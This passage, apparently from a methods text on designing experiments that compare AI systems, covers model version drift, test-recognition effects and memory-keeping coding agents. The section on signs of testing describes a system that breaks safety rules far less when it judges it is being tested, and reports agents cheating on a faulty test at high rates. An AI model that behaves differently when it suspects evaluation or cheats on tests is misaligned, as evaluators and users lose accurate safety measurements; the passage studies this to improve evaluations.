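All these designs assume that a label such as "system A" refers to the same thing throughout. In the requirements experiment, "with ChatGPT" meant a model from the GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 family, depending on the student's subscription and remaining quota, so the estimate is an average over versions. If heavy use early in an experiment exhausts a user's quota and leaves them with a weaker model later, the earlier period affects later results through the change of model.

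A provider can also update a system partway through the trial. Suppose A succeeds on 70% of tasks in period 1 and, after an update, on 76% in period 2, while B stays at 66%. Without carryover, the AB/BA estimate averages A's advantages of 4 and 10 points and gives 7. This estimate is unbiased for the average advantage over both periods, but a company that adopts A now will get the 10-point advantage.

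Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the version and settings, as Vaid did for the OpenAI models. Products used through a website often do not allow this. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems through their public web interfaces to reproduce what ordinary users see, and accepted that other features of the deployed products might influence the answers. (The "drift" in the title is distance from a reference answer, not change over time.) If the version cannot be fixed, running A and B close together in random order ensures that an update affects both equally often. A log of dates and versions also lets the analyst estimate the effect separately before and after the update.

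### Signs that the system is being tested

The other carriers can make the comparison between A and B unfair. Signs of a test, however, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files, can be equally common for both systems. Randomisation then works as intended, and the estimate is unbiased for the contexts in the test, but it can still be wrong for deployment, where those signs are absent.

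Suppose system A breaks a safety rule in 2% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 20% of other runs, while system B breaks it in 8% of both kinds of run. If A classifies 90% of test runs as tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, so A appears safer than B. If A classifies only 5% of real uses as tests, its rate in real use is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%, more than twice B's.

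In one of Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about the test roughly quadrupled the difference in cheating rates between two real models. All agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, and some also saw a note with an admission that the test was faulty. Without the note, 95% of gpt-5.6-luna agents and 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, a gap of 9 percentage points. With the note, the rates were 81% and 44%, a gap of 37 points. This is not evidence of test recognition, because the agents did not have to work out that they were in an experiment.

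An analyst could try to reweight the results, as in the example of clear and vague instructions, but this requires test runs in every kind of context that occurs in deployment and a record of everything that changes the difference between the systems. If all test runs contain signs of a test, the data do not show how the systems behave without them. A regression can still predict that behavior, but the prediction could be biased if the regression is wrong, because contexts were not randomly assigned to testing or real use.

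Sorting runs by whether the system mentions a test helps, but it is not enough. Systems may be more likely to treat some tasks as tests than others, and they may do so without mentioning it. A better experiment randomises the signs that a task is a test. For each task, the evaluator prepares one version with the suspected signs and one without, and runs both systems on both versions. This shows how much those signs affect the results. The evaluator may have missed other signs, so monitoring after release and tasks taken from real use provide evidence that the experiment cannot.

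### Choosing a design for two agents with memory

Suppose a company wants to compare two coding agents, A and B. Each keeps notes that the other cannot read. Suppose also that A scores 60 points on its first task in a code base and gains 2 points for every earlier task it did there, while B starts at 64 and gains half a point per earlier task. The company plans ten tasks per code base.

If the evaluator empties the memory before every task, A scores 60 and B scores 64, so B is 4 points better. If one agent does all ten tasks in a code base, A averages 69 points and B 66.25, so A is 2.75 points better. On the tenth task alone, A leads by 9.5.

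If a coin toss chooses the agent for each task and both agents keep their notes, each agent has done about half of the earlier tasks, and A averages 64.5 and B about 65.1. Each of the three designs correctly estimates a different quantity. The standard errors in the table assume 1,000 runs, lasting differences between code bases with a standard deviation of 12 points, and noise of 20 points per run.

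| Design | A minus B | Standard error | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory, run both agents on 500 tasks | −4.0 | 1.3 | The difference on one-off tasks |
| Toss a coin for each of ten tasks in 100 code bases | −0.6 | 1.5 | The immediate effect while the agents share the work |
| Give each of 100 code bases to one agent for all ten tasks | +2.75 | 2.7 | The difference between using only A and using only B |

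Fresh and Shin draw a similar distinction for chatbots between the effect of a single message and the effect of a policy, which governs a chatbot's replies throughout a conversation. Only the last design in the table compares policies directly.

If the company tossed a coin for each task, it would need a marginal structural model with the right pattern for how notes accumulate to get the 2.75 points from the data. It should also leave out the usual random effect for each code base, because including it can bias the estimate when earlier assignments affect later outcomes.

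A company that already uses A may instead want to know whether to switch. It could copy A's memory after nine tasks and give the tenth task to both agents. A would score 78, and B would score 64 because it can't read the notes. If both agents started from B's memory after nine tasks, B would score 68.5 and A would score 60. The agent already in use has an advantage on the next task, so this test is of little help to a new customer choosing between them.

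A new customer who will keep one agent for a long time needs the comparison of whole histories, which requires the most code bases. To detect a difference of 2.75 points with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 760. Adjusting for a difficulty measure that is recorded beforehand and explains half of the variance between code bases would reduce this to about 460. Each code base receives a single treatment, ten tasks with the same agent, so the evaluator can average its ten scores and use ordinary G-computation. In a large experiment, the comparison would not be biased even if the regression on difficulty had the wrong shape, although the agents' behaviour depends on everything they have stored.
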